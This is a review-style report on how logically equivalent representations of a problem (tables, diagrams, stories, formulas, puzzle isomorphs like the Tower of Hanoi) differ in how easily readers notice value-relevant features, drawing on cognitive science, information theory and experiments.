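# When equivalent representations of a problem make value-relevant features easy or hard to notice

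## What counts as the same information, and as a feature that matters

The same problem can take the form of a list, a table, a diagram, a story, a formula or a set of rules. Two forms can contain the same facts and still differ in which ones a reader notices. This matters most when the reader misses a fact they would have cared about, such as a harm to somebody or a broken promise. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied this effect, often under different names.

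In an invented example, a delivery firm logs eight orders in the sequence they arrived, with the district and the customer's wait beside each.

| Order | District | Wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 12 |
| 2 | South | 41 |
| 3 | North | 15 |
| 4 | South | 44 |
| 5 | North | 11 |
| 6 | South | 39 |
| 7 | North | 14 |
| 8 | South | 43 |

A manager skimming this log would probably conclude that waits vary a lot, and perhaps that they average about 27 minutes. The manager could also sort the same rows by district.

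| District | Waits in minutes (order number in brackets) | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| North | 12 (1), 15 (3), 11 (5), 14 (7) | 13 |
| South | 41 (2), 44 (4), 39 (6), 43 (8) | 41.75 |

Customers in the south wait more than three times as long on average as those in the north. Every wait in the north is 15 minutes or less, and every wait in the south is at least 39. The log already contained this information, and the manager could have calculated both means with two sums and two divisions, but it was hard to think of doing so.

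Sorting by district makes changes over time harder to notice. If the manager wants to know whether service slowed down during the shift, the log is the better form. The first four orders averaged 28 minutes and the last four 26.75, so service did not slow down. To find this from the district table, she would first have to put the order numbers back in sequence.

### The basic terms

In this report, a representation is a particular way of setting out a problem, such as the log or the district table. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, instead apply the word to states inside a brain or an artificial neural network, though they doubt that any single definition would satisfy everyone, themselves included. They distinguish whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format the system can readily use,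 and whether the system actually uses it. Their standard example of useful information in an unusable format is the signal leaving the retina, which contains the identity of the object in view but needs much more processing before the brain can use it. The log is roughly similar for a manager who cares about fairness, because it contains the relevant information in a form that needs further processing before the manager can readily use it.

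Two representations are informationally equivalent when a reader can infer the same things from either one. Herbert Simon's test, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, is whether you can build each from the other without losing anything. A formula for distance and an English sentence stating the same relation pass this test. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations computationally equivalent when they are informationally equivalent and any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. The log and the district table are informationally but not computationally equivalent, as are most of the interesting cases.

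A value-relevant feature is a fact about the problem that bears on what the decision-maker, or the people affected, care about. Whether a fact qualifies depends on the aim. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant while the rat looks for food, but becomes relevant when it looks for a place to climb out. The gap between the districts qualifies because the southern customers have a stake in it, even if the manager has never considered fairness.

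One kind of value-relevant feature is a constraint, a requirement or prohibition that a solution must respect whatever else it achieves. Suppose the firm has promised that nobody will wait more than 40 minutes. Orders 2, 4 and 8 break that promise, and even an excellent average would not make up for it. The average of 27 minutes also doesn't show that the promise is broken.

Salience is how readily a given reader notices a feature in a given representation. Toribio (2024) quotes a related definition from the philosophy of perception, in which a pattern of salience is the perceptual system's "selection of certain features in an environment as relevant", so that attention can settle on them. Salience depends on the reader because the same display can be obvious to one person and opaque to another. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated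 traffic stop in which a gun lay in plain view on the dashboard. About 58% of police trainees failed to notice it, compared with a third of experienced officers. Salience also depends on the reader's current task. In another study the paper describes, neuroradiologists doing a routine read missed known lesions in 21 of 60 patients, while two radiologists who were told to look for that type of lesion on the same scans found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60.

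### Three grades of equivalence

Researchers often call two versions of a problem "equivalent" without much discussion, but the word covers claims of very different strength. It helps to separate three grades of equivalence.

In grade (a), each form follows from the other by logic or arithmetic alone. The delivery log and the district table qualify, as long as the table keeps the order numbers. *Evaluating Free Rides and Observational Advantages in Set Visualizations* (Blake, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) gives a purely logical pair. It starts from five sentences about travellers. According to these, everyone who had visited Denmark had also visited Germany, everyone who had visited Oman or Uganda had also visited Denmark, and nobody had visited both Germany and Mali, or both Uganda and Oman. If we draw a circle for each country's visitors, Uganda's must go inside Denmark's, which must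 go inside Germany's, and Mali's must be separate from all three. The drawing shows that everyone who visited Uganda also visited Germany, though none of the five sentences states it. A fact that is explicit in one form but can only be inferred from an equivalent one is an "observational advantage" of the first form. *What Makes an Effective Representation of Information* (Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima, 2017) defines this notion formally.

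A machine can in principle check sameness at this grade. *Structure Transfer* (Raggi, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) presents a calculus that converts a representation in one system, such as set algebra, into a representation in another, such as circle diagrams, and guarantees that a chosen relation, such as sameness of meaning, holds between the two. The guarantee assumes that the calculus has been given correct knowledge of how the systems correspond. That assumption is safe for set algebra and circle diagrams, but in many everyday conversions, whether the relation holds depends mostly on it.

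Those conversions make up grade (b), where a reader can derive one form from the other only with background knowledge. For example, a car that burns 6 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres uses 900 litres over 15,000 kilometres a year, which costs 1,620 euros at 1.80 euros a litre. The annual cost is a translated attribute because it expresses one property of the car, its fuel use, in another unit. A buyer who does not know the price of petrol or how far she drives cannot make the translation. So if buyers respond more strongly to the cost figure, it may have drawn their attention to information they already had, or it may have told them something they did not know. Grade (b) evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations unless the researchers also supplied the conversion rate or checked who knew it.

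In grade (c), the writer intends two forms to say the same thing and raters agree that they do, but there is no derivation. Raters would probably accept "Never give a customer's address to an outside firm" and "Customers' addresses stay within the company" as equivalent, but the two rules may differ on whether a dispatcher can give an address to a self-employed driver. The first seems to permit it, because a driver is not a firm, while the second is unclear. Most rewordings of stories and rules fall into this grade. It is the weakest of the three because raters can overlook the same difference that the writer overlooked.

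Some pairs of representations fail every grade of equivalence because one leaves out information that the other contains. Suppose the delivery log had a column for contents, order 6 was insulin, and a clerk rewrote the log as a paragraph of prose without mentioning it. A reader of the paragraph who treats order 6 like any other parcel has not overlooked anything, because the paragraph did not include that fact. An experiment comparing these two versions would measure the effect of the clerk's omission. Summaries also lose information, though less visibly. If the firm publishes only the two means, 13 and 41.75, readers cannot recover the eight waits from them, although anyone with the log can check the means. Simon's example of a one-way loss is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box that seems to flip between two orientations. One can reproduce the drawing from a description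 that labels one face as the front, but cannot tell from the drawing alone which face the description put in front.

Even a flawless derivation of one form from another does not capture what a reader can infer from somebody's choice of form. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* with a measuring cup filled to the midpoint. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent, but speakers are more likely to call the cup half empty if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns something about its history. Similarly, the manager who receives a table sorted by district may reasonably guess that somebody suspects a problem with the districts. Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects* that one can usually check logical equivalence by inspection, but finding out whether two wordings convey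 the same information requires empirical study of how people choose their words. A grade (a) pair is therefore guaranteed only to state the same facts.

### Noticing, weighing and acting

Suppose the manager reads the district table and changes nothing. She may not have noticed the gap. She may have noticed it but thought it unimportant, because the south lies across a slow bridge and customers there expect to wait. Or she may think it plainly unfair but leave the rota alone because another driver costs money. These possible failures occur at different steps. Noticing is registering a feature, weighing is giving it importance in a judgement, and acting is letting it govern what one does.

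Moral psychology has a similar division. Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, reviews work built on the psychologist James Rest's four components of moral action: sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. A person can fall short at any of them, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at another. On a test for dental students, scores for spotting ethical issues correlated at 0.51 with scores for moral reasoning among freshmen, and at a statistically insignificant 0.24 among juniors. The philosopher Lawrence Blum similarly argues in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994) that good principles and skill in deliberation may be of no use to someone who does not see that a situation calls for them.

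In practice the steps are easy to confuse. Jordan opens with a Ford recall coordinator in the 1970s who looked at photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died and voted against recalling the car. She uses the case to illustrate what can happen when a person does not recognise issues that affect others. But he had seen the photographs, and by his own later account his concern for the people had faded over his time in the job, which sounds at least as much like a change in weighing as a failure to notice. Some of the instruments also confuse the steps. One scale for supervisors of counsellors runs from 1, for no mention of the moral issues in a case, to 5, for recommending action because of them. A supervisor who saw a breach of confidentiality, considered it minor and proposed nothing would lose points on a scale meant to measure sensitivity.

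Asking people what they noticed is more direct, and Hults and colleagues require either this or an action that unambiguously reveals noticing. The answers still need careful interpretation. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) had people judge which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer, and on the fourth trial added an unexpected red line to one side. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people had to choose whether the line had been on the left or the right, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This group result cannot identify which individuals had seen something, but it suggests that noticing comes in degrees and that a plain "no" understates what people noticed.

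Many studies record only what people finally did, not what they noticed or how they weighed it. The usual method is an invariance test, which changes only the representation and checks whether the answer stays the same. The result is often a flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes. For rules given to an AI model or agent, the usual measure of final behavior is a compliance rate, the share of runs in which it obeys.

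A flip does not by itself prove that one form hid something. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, gives the example of someone who picks an orange when an apple was also available. The choice doesn't show whether they preferred the orange or never noticed the apple. Caplin credits the point to the economists Block and Marschak, who in 1960 distinguished how perceptible an option's characteristics are from how desirable they are, and warned that ordinary choice data mix the two. The warning has had limited effect. Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, looked at highly cited research on consumers who fail to use available information and found that most of it presumes a single explanation or lumps several together.

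Suppose the delivery firm's manager did nothing after seeing the log, but moved a driver to the south after seeing the district table. She may have only noticed the gap in the table. She may have known about it for weeks, but felt it was more serious when she saw the two means side by side. She may have taken the table as a hint from her boss. Or she may have had no settled view on whether the south deserved another driver. In that case, neither decision need have been a mistake, as McKenzie and colleagues argue for choices generally. An unchanged decision would be just as hard to interpret, because she could have noticed the gap both times and not cared.

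Caplin favours recording people's choices together with the facts that held when they chose, which can help show what they registered. A researcher could give the manager many logs, some with a gap between the districts and some without, and check whether her staffing decisions vary with the gap. If they do, and the log was her only source, she must have registered the gap at least in part. If they don't, someone would have to ask her what the log contained to find out whether she registered it.

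The evidence on how form affects these steps comes from theory, experiments on problem solving and choice, field trials, and accident inquiries. More recent studies test language models on reworded problems and rules, or directly measure attention and the models' internal states.

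## Theory: why the same information costs more to extract from one form than from another

The delivery firm's manager could have found the gap between the districts in either table, but finding it in the log took more work. Cognitive scientists, logicians and computer scientists have all tried to specify what that work is and how much of it a given form requires. Their theories deal with whether a reader notices a fact, not with how heavily she weighs it or what she does about it.

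### Data plus operations

Simon defined a representation as a way of organising data together with the operations that are fast on data organised that way. A list and an array can hold the same items, but their fast operations differ. In a list, the fast operation is stepping from one item to the next, so reaching the fortieth item from the top takes 39 steps. In an array, every item has coordinates, so a program can go directly to row 4, column 2.

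Simon illustrated the idea with a rectangle twice as wide as it is high. A vertical line divides it into two squares, and a diagonal joins two opposite corners. The problem is to determine whether the two lines cross inside the rectangle. One could prove from the axioms of geometry that they must, or give the points coordinates and solve two simultaneous equations, or draw the figure and look. All three versions contain the same information, but he thought most people would find the proof hardest and the drawing easiest. Drawing the two lines puts the crossing point on the paper, even though nobody set out to draw it.

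His evidence was informal. He described a slightly more elaborate figure to people in words and asked them to compare two of its segments in their heads. Most could tell which was longer, but fewer than half could tell that it was twice as long.

### Search, recognition and inference

Larkin and Simon applied this idea to whole problems. They modelled the problem solver as a program made of rules. The program finds data that might satisfy a rule's conditions (search), checks whether they do (recognition) and, if they do, adds the rule's conclusion (inference). It attends to one place at a time and moves along the links that the format provides. In a list, each sentence links only to the next, whereas in a diagram each location links to every adjacent location, and everything at one location is available at once.

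One of their examples is a problem with three pulleys and two weights. Weight 1 hangs from one end of a rope that passes over pulley A, and the other end of that rope holds up part of weight 2. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, then under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C holds up the rest of weight 2. Nothing moves, and the ropes and pulleys have no weight or friction. The problem is to find how many times heavier weight 2 is than weight 1.

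Most readers will probably want to draw this problem, and Larkin and Simon report that everyone they observed did. Larkin and Simon then worked through it using sentences and using a diagram. The sentence version is a list of 25 short statements, such as one saying that weight 1 hangs from a particular rope. The diagram version contains the same statements with locations in place of names, so the two are equivalent by construction. If weight 1 counts as 1 unit, the solution takes seven steps.

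| Step | Conclusion | Statements searched in the list | Possible false starts in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rope holding weight 1 has tension 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | Same rope, other side of pulley A: 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | Rope holding pulley A: 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | Same rope, between pulleys B and C: 2 | 19 | 0 |
| 5 | Same rope, beyond pulley C: 2 | 14 | 1 |
| 6 | Rope joining pulley C to weight 2: 4 | 22 | 0 |
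| 7 | Weight 2 is 1 + 4 = 5 | 31 | 0 |

The list version requires 138 checks in total. In the diagram version, the next relevant fact is always at the current location or close by, so the program never searches the rest of the data. At three steps it could try a rule that doesn't apply yet, but the attempt would fail immediately. The inferences are identical in both versions, so nearly all the difference comes from search.

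Larkin and Simon counted these operations under simple assumptions about attention rather than timing people. They assumed that the program can move easily to an adjacent location and take in everything there at once, so some of the diagram's advantage comes from these assumptions.

Step 1 shows why certain constraints are easy to miss in a list. Its rule applies only if no other rope holds weight 1, and checking this in an unsorted list requires reading all of it. Similarly, to confirm that the delivery firm kept its promise that nobody would wait more than 40 minutes, the manager has to check every row of the log. On a chart of the waits with a line drawn at 40, she would only have to look above the line.

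In Larkin and Simon's geometry example, recognition takes most of the effort. Two lines cross between a pair of parallel lines, and the task is to prove that the two triangles they form are congruent. The relevant theorems are about angles, segments and triangles, but the text mentions few of these. The program started with 15 statements and had to add 78 more, in 41 steps, just to describe what anyone looking at the drawing would see. The geometric reasoning then took five steps. Larkin and Simon assumed that people looking at the drawing get those 78 statements with practically no effort.

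A diagram can also make facts that people care about easier to notice. Larkin and Simon discuss a graph of supply and demand in which a tax on manufacturers moves the supply curve up by the amount of the tax. A reader can see that the new crossing point is higher than the old one, but by less than the tax. Buyers therefore pay only part of the tax, and sellers pay the rest. Someone working from the equations could calculate this too, but would first have to think to ask who pays.

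How easily information can be extracted from a representation depends on the reader. Physics professors complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon suggest that the students may lack the rules for drawing physical conclusions from them, which would make the diagrams largely useless to them. In chess, anyone can see that a given square is empty, but it takes some training to see an open file, a column of empty squares running towards the opponent's side. The choice of diagram also matters, because every diagram makes some inferences easy, but those inferences may have nothing to do with the problem.

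### How far the computer analogy goes

Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, argues that the comparison with computers supports a weaker conclusion than Simon wanted. He imagines a university that keeps its student files in a basement, ordered by student number. Finding a file by number takes about as long with thousands of students as with three, but finding one by name can mean going through every file. Alphabetical order would make names quick to find, but the archivists would have to keep making room on the shelves for new students.

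If the archivists leave the shelves alone and write an alphabetical index without telling the staff upstairs, the staff can ask for a file by name, get it within minutes, and not know that the files haven't moved. By Simon's definition, they are now using an alphabetical archive. Waszek concludes that the definition amounts to a list of fast operations and leaves out physical form. Simon sometimes wrote as if the organisation of the data mattered in its own right. Waszek replies that this either reduces to fast operations again or ties the account to a particular kind of hardware, so that it no longer covers minds, paper and computers together.

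This weakens the claims about diagrams. Larkin and Simon's "diagram" of the pulleys is a data structure that makes it quick to find whatever is connected to a given part, and a table of connections could do the same. A person looking at the real drawing could also spot a symmetry or the lowest weight, which the data structure does not make easy. And since an expert sees patterns in a geometrical drawing that a novice does not, the same drawing would count as a different representation for each of them.

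Forms can still be compared relative to a particular way of using them. Someone who traces the ropes from part to part has less searching to do in the drawing than in the list, but that doesn't show that the drawing is better in general. A more general claim would need an account of which patterns people can learn to see quickly, which Waszek calls "a tall order". The explanation would also be circular if researchers inferred a reader's fast operations from what she finds easy, then used those operations to explain why she finds it easy.

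### Free rides

Logicians avoid some of these difficulties by studying which facts a form displays rather than how quickly people read them. One of them, Atsushi Shimojima, introduced the term "free ride" for a fact that appears in a diagram as a by-product of drawing other facts. *Tactical Diagrammatic Reasoning* (2017) mentions free rides when discussing how Euler diagrams, which use closed curves to stand for sets, differ from logics written in sentences.

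Suppose, for example, that all of a hospital's night staff are agency workers, and that no agency worker gets sick pay.

```
+-- Agency workers --------+      +-- Staff with sick pay --+
|                          |      |                         |
|   +-- Night staff ---+   |      |                         |
|   |                  |   |      |                         |
|   +------------------+   |      |                         |
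|                          |      |                         |
+--------------------------+      +-------------------------+
```

Suppose a staff handbook says that all night staff are agency workers and that no agency workers get sick pay. Someone drawing these facts would put a box for night staff inside a box for agency workers, and a box for staff with sick pay wholly outside it. The drawing then also shows that no night staff get sick pay, because the night staff and sick pay boxes cannot overlap. Neither sentence in the handbook states this, and although combining them is easy, a reader has to think of doing it, particularly if the sentences are several pages apart.

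A free ride depends on how someone produced the diagram. Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima dropped this condition in their later theory of observational advantages, which compares two finished forms that state the same facts. A fact counts as observable if a relation among the marks on the page already expresses it, as the separate boxes express that the night staff have no sick pay.

Diagrams of the same facts can also differ in how much work they take to read. In Euler diagrams, a common convention is to shade empty regions, so one could draw all three boxes overlapping and shade the regions that contain nobody. To see that no night staff get sick pay, the reader would then have to find two regions, one for night staff with sick pay who are agency workers and one for those who are not, and check that both are shaded.

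People may miss even a fact that is observable in this sense. A hospital manager using the drawing to plan recruitment might never notice what it shows about sick pay.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Claude Shannon's information theory, the standard way of measuring information, assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, two forms that determine each other always contain the same amount of information about anything, so the theory doesn't capture any of these differences. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) develops a measure for readers with limited computing power.

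X is what the reader sees, and Y is what she wants to know. Her predictive family, V, is the set of prediction methods available to her. Each method takes either X or no input and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. She is always free to ignore X. Her penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the true value. It is 0 if she was certain and right, and 1 bit if she gave the true value a 50% chance.

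Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average penalty that methods in V can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, when the reader sees X. Let H_V(Y | ∅) be the lowest average penalty when she sees nothing. Predictive V-information is the difference between them:

```
I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)
```

If the family V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's measure. For smaller families it can be much lower. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a message encrypted with a standard public-key cipher contains as much information in Shannon's terms as the original, because unlimited computing power could recover it. For a human reader, the encrypted message contains almost no usable information. Decrypting it creates some, whereas in Shannon's theory processing a message can never add information about anything else.

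A smaller example illustrates the formula. A plant has two valves, a and b. Each is open (1) or shut (0) with equal probability, independently of the other, and there is danger when exactly one is open. A control panel could display either (a, b) or (a, danger). The displays are equivalent by logic alone, since a and b determine whether there is danger, and a and danger determine b.

The reader in this example is a linear classifier. It multiplies each displayed value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total score into a probability of danger. A score of 0 means 50%, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. There is danger half the time, so without any display the best prediction is always 50%, which gives an average log loss of 1 bit.

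With (a, danger), the classifier can set the weight on a to 0 and the weight on danger to 10. If the constant is −5, the score is 5 when there is danger and −5 when there isn't. The average penalty falls to about 0.01 bits, so the classifier has gained about 0.99 bits of information. Larger weights can bring the gain as close to 1 bit as one likes.

With (a, b), the classifier needs high scores for the dangerous states, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and low scores for the safe states, (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the weights are p and q and the constant is c, the dangerous states score c + q and c + p, and the safe states score c and c + p + q. Both pairs add up to 2c + p + q, so no choice of weights can give the dangerous states a higher average score than the safe ones. Since a confident mistake adds more to the penalty than an equally confident success reduces it, the classifier does best by giving every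 state a score of 0. It then predicts 50% every time, so the penalty remains 1 bit and the usable information is 0.

The (a, danger) display also has a drawback, because the reader has to work out whether valve b is open. Valve b is open when either a is open or there is danger, but not both, so this is the same kind of problem as working out danger from (a, b).

| Display | Usable information about danger | Usable information about valve b |
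|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 0 bits | approaches 1 bit |
| (a, danger) | approaches 1 bit | 0 bits |

A slightly more capable classifier, one that can also use the product of the two displayed values, would do equally well with both displays. Danger equals a + b − 2ab, so this classifier gets the full bit about danger from (a, b). Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the same point about neural networks, where two internal states that look different to a rigid observer may look the same to a more flexible one.

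The formula gives an average over all cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also defines a version for single cases, which can be negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring its input. This could help identify cases where a generally useful format misleads the model.

### Stronger readers, and readers that learn

More computing power does not always make equivalent forms equally usable. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers a string of random bits shown either plainly or after scrambling by a one-way permutation, a reversible function that is easy to compute but infeasible to undo. Both versions contain the same information. The reader has to say whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd, which is the danger question with more valves. A reader can work this out quickly from the plain version, but no reader with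 a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better than guessing from the scrambled one. The proof assumes that one-way permutations exist, which nobody has proved. Everyday formats are presumably far less extreme, but the result shows that a reader who can use information in one form may be unable to use it in an equivalent form.

Xu and colleagues' measure also leaves out the work of finding a good method. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make this criticism and propose a measure for readers that learn from data within a time limit. From the programs that run within that limit, they choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, meaning the structure that the reader can learn. The remaining bits measure what still looks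 random to the reader. Pure noise has almost no epiplexity because it contains nothing to learn, and a simple repeating pattern has little because a very short program describes it.

Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same large collection of chess games in two logically equivalent formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. The position follows straightforwardly from the moves, but recovering the moves from the position requires inferring what happened in between. With enough computing power, the position-first format was harder for the models to predict, but they learned more structure from it. After further training on new tasks, the position-first models matched the others on chess puzzles and were significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

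So a reader may not learn the most from the format that makes an answer easiest to extract. But this experiment measured what models learned from a very large number of games, not what a reader notices on a single page.

### What has to come from outside the theory

These theories do not determine which features matter. Larkin and Simon gave their program the question about the weights, and Xu and colleagues' formula requires somebody to choose Y. Soltanalian studies information that has to serve questions not yet known, but somebody still has to specify the range of possible questions in advance. Epiplexity needs no question, but Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures how much structure is learned, whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task.

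The valves show why this gap is hard to fill with a better measure. There are 16 possible yes-or-no questions about the state of two valves, including the two whose answer is always yes or always no. A linear classifier can answer 14 of them from (a, b), all except whether there is danger and whether there is none. It can also answer 14 from (a, danger), all except whether valve b is open and whether it is shut. Neither display is better by this count. We prefer (a, danger) because an accident matters more than the position of valve b, and no measure of information includes that judgement.

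We also can't predict from theory which question a particular reader will ask. In Xu and colleagues' sense, the gap between the districts was fully usable information even in the log, because the delivery firm's manager could add and divide. But nothing in the log gave her a reason to do so. Researchers have to observe readers working on actual problems to learn when they do such calculations unprompted.

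## Experiments on puzzles, diagrams and statistical displays

Two players take turns picking unused numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Although its rules involve arithmetic, the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The University of Kentucky's *Game of Fifteen* proves this by arranging the numbers in a magic square.

```
8  1  6
3  5  7
4  9  2
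```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers does. So a player has a winning set exactly when she has a line in this square.

Suppose your opponent has 8 and 2, you have 5, and it is your turn. If you take 4, you threaten to complete 4, 5 and 6, so she has to take 6. But then she can win with either 1 (8 + 6 + 1) or 7 (6 + 2 + 7), and you can't block both. In the square, she has three corners and the two sides between them are open, a trap that most players of noughts and crosses know. You could have avoided it by taking any of the remaining odd numbers, which are in the middle of the sides.

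In *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes in a Distributed Problem Solving* (Zhang, 1993), 80 students each played one of four versions of this game against a computer. One version used lines and another used numbers. In the other two, each of nine large circles contained several small shapes or coloured dots, and a player won by taking three circles with a shape or colour in common. The versions are equivalent by logic and arithmetic alone (grade (a)). The computer always took a corner first and never lost, so the students' task was to get ten draws in a row within 50 games. To draw, a student had to take the centre and then a side.

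Students succeeded most often with lines, then with colours, and least often with shapes and numbers, which showed no detectable difference. Zhang had predicted that colours would be easier than shapes, because people can search a whole display for a colour at once but have to check shapes one by one. The tie between shapes and numbers is more surprising, because students could see the winning sets in the shapes version but had to calculate them in the numbers version. Displaying a fact may not help much if finding it takes as long as working it out.

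Even the line version contains a misleading cue. Four lines pass through the centre, three through each corner and two through each side, so the centre looks like the best first move and a corner the best second move. Students chose the centre first more often in this version than in the others, but a corner is the wrong second move. *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms* reports a related experiment in which people who played a better version learned faster and found a more general form of the strategy.

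### Disks, monsters and cups of coffee

Psychologists have studied the Tower of Hanoi and puzzles equivalent to it particularly closely. Three disks of different sizes sit on three pegs, and the solver must move them into a target arrangement, moving one disk at a time and never putting a disk on a smaller one. In the 1970s John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote the puzzle as stories about three monsters holding globes. In the "Move" stories the monsters pass globes to each other, and in the "Change" stories they make their globes grow or shrink.

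| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Globe | Monster |
| Peg | Monster | Size of globe |
| Only the top disk on a peg can move | If a monster holds two globes, only the larger can move | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's can change |
| No disk may go on a smaller one | No globe may go to a monster holding a larger one | No globe may change to the size of a larger monster's globe |

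The largest globe or monster corresponds to the smallest disk. Each version has the same legal positions and moves, so a solution to one translates into a solution to the others.

The versions take very different amounts of time to solve. *Thinking With a Mouse* (Lewis and Spoor, 1993) reports Hayes and Simon's 1977 finding that people needed less than two minutes on average for the disks and about half an hour for Monster Change. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tested more versions in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was again the original puzzle with disks and pegs.

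*Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) summarises the 1985 study's explanation, which starts with the work of checking whether a move is legal. In Monster Move, people could quickly compare two globes held by the same monster. They took longer when different monsters held the globes, probably because they had to keep one globe in mind while looking at the other. In Monster Change, they also had to imagine a globe at its new size before comparing it. When the researchers flashed single moves on a screen and asked whether each was legal, people took longer to answer the more things they had to imagine.

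These differences were too small to explain the gap in solution times on their own, but they also affected planning. People typically made slow moves for a long time and ended up as far from the goal as when they started, then solved the puzzle in a rapid final run, often within the last minute or so. The final run was nearly the same in every version, so the gap came from the slow period before it. The researchers concluded that remembering and checking the rules took up the memory people needed to plan even two moves ahead. Once practice had made the rules easier to use, people could plan, and they solved the puzzle almost immediately. Kotovsky and Kushmerick built this explanation into a program whose working memory held only about five items, and used it to account for the relative difficulty of the versions.

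Lewis and Spoor instead think Monster Change is hard because objects in everyday life don't change size on command, so people have no ready mental model of what will happen. Students who used a computer version, where clicking on a globe changed its size, solved Monster Change in about half the time of those working on paper. With the disks, though, students using the screen made more moves and took longer. However, only six students worked on paper, and they averaged 42 minutes, compared with 14 for a similar group in the 1985 study. Differences between groups of students can evidently be as large as the effect of the screen.

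A physical model doesn't always help. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon gave some people model monsters with balloons for globes. These people averaged 19 minutes on the puzzle, compared with 14 for people without the model. Lewis and Spoor suggest that because people had to work valves to inflate and deflate the balloons, they waited too long to see the result of an idea.

They also question how equivalent the versions are. Without the rules, three disks can sit on three pegs in 60 ways, because their order on a peg matters, but three monsters can hold globes of three sizes in only 27 ways. The versions match exactly only once the rules exclude the extra arrangements. That exclusion depends partly on something every solver already knows, that a disk can't leave the bottom of a stack while others sit on top of it. So the legal positions and moves are equivalent at grade (a), but a solver needs background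 knowledge to work them out from the objects, as in grade (b).

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, tested the effect of building rules into objects. Eighteen students played a waitress in three versions of the puzzle, which used oranges on plates, rings on poles, and stackable cups full of coffee. The sizes were reversed, so larger objects went on top.

| Rule | Oranges | Rings | Coffee |
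|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object at a time | Memorised | Memorised | Memorised |
| An object may only go where it will be the largest | Memorised | Memorised | Built in |
| Only the largest object in a place may leave it | Memorised | Built in | Built in |

Students working with rings or coffee cups didn't need to memorise the third rule because the largest object was on top. Those working with coffee cups didn't need to memorise the second rule either, because placing a small cup on a larger full one would spill the coffee.

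The puzzle was easier when more of its rules were built in. Students were significantly faster and made significantly fewer errors with coffee than with oranges. The results for rings, the intermediate version, are less certain. Students made significantly fewer errors with rings than with oranges, but the differences in time and number of moves were only suggestive, and no difference between rings and coffee was significant. The only rules students broke were the ones they had memorised.

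The students broke some of the rules even though they knew them. Each had to recite all the memorised rules twice without a mistake before starting. Presumably they did not recall the relevant rule when they made the move. Readers may likewise overlook rules listed at the top of a page, since they have to remember to apply each one to every step.

The absence of errors on built-in rules is harder to interpret. A student moving one ring at a time cannot take the bottom ring off a pole while another sits above it, so she will obey the rule whether or not she notices it. In the coffee version, nothing physically stops her from putting a small cup on a large one, so she has to foresee the spill and know that a waitress shouldn't spill coffee in front of customers. Zhang and Norman acknowledge that this rule rests on cultural knowledge. This version also comes closest to testing whether people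 notice a value-relevant feature, because the objects make a bad consequence obvious.

The coffee may also have helped students find a good strategy. In 16 of the 18 coffee games, they moved the smallest cup to its final place first, which makes the rest of the puzzle easy. They did the same with the smallest orange in 11 of 18 games and the smallest ring in 10 of 18.

Building information into the objects does not always make a measurable difference. In another experiment, Zhang and Norman varied whether the ranking of the pieces was visible in their sizes or had to be remembered as an order of colours. The 36 students were somewhat slower and made more errors with colours, but neither difference was significant. Remembering that red comes before green and green before yellow was probably too easy to interfere with the task. Students were faster when the pieces' positions gave the ranking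 than when either sizes or colours did.

People rarely notice that two versions of the Tower of Hanoi are the same problem. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) gave 37 people twelve problems in each of three versions. Afterwards, only two people could accurately describe what the versions had in common. Yet solution times fell from one version to the next, so people had learned something they could reuse, even though most couldn't say what it was. The benefit can take time to appear. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), practice on a Move problem made no difference to the first attempt at a Change problem, but helped by the third.

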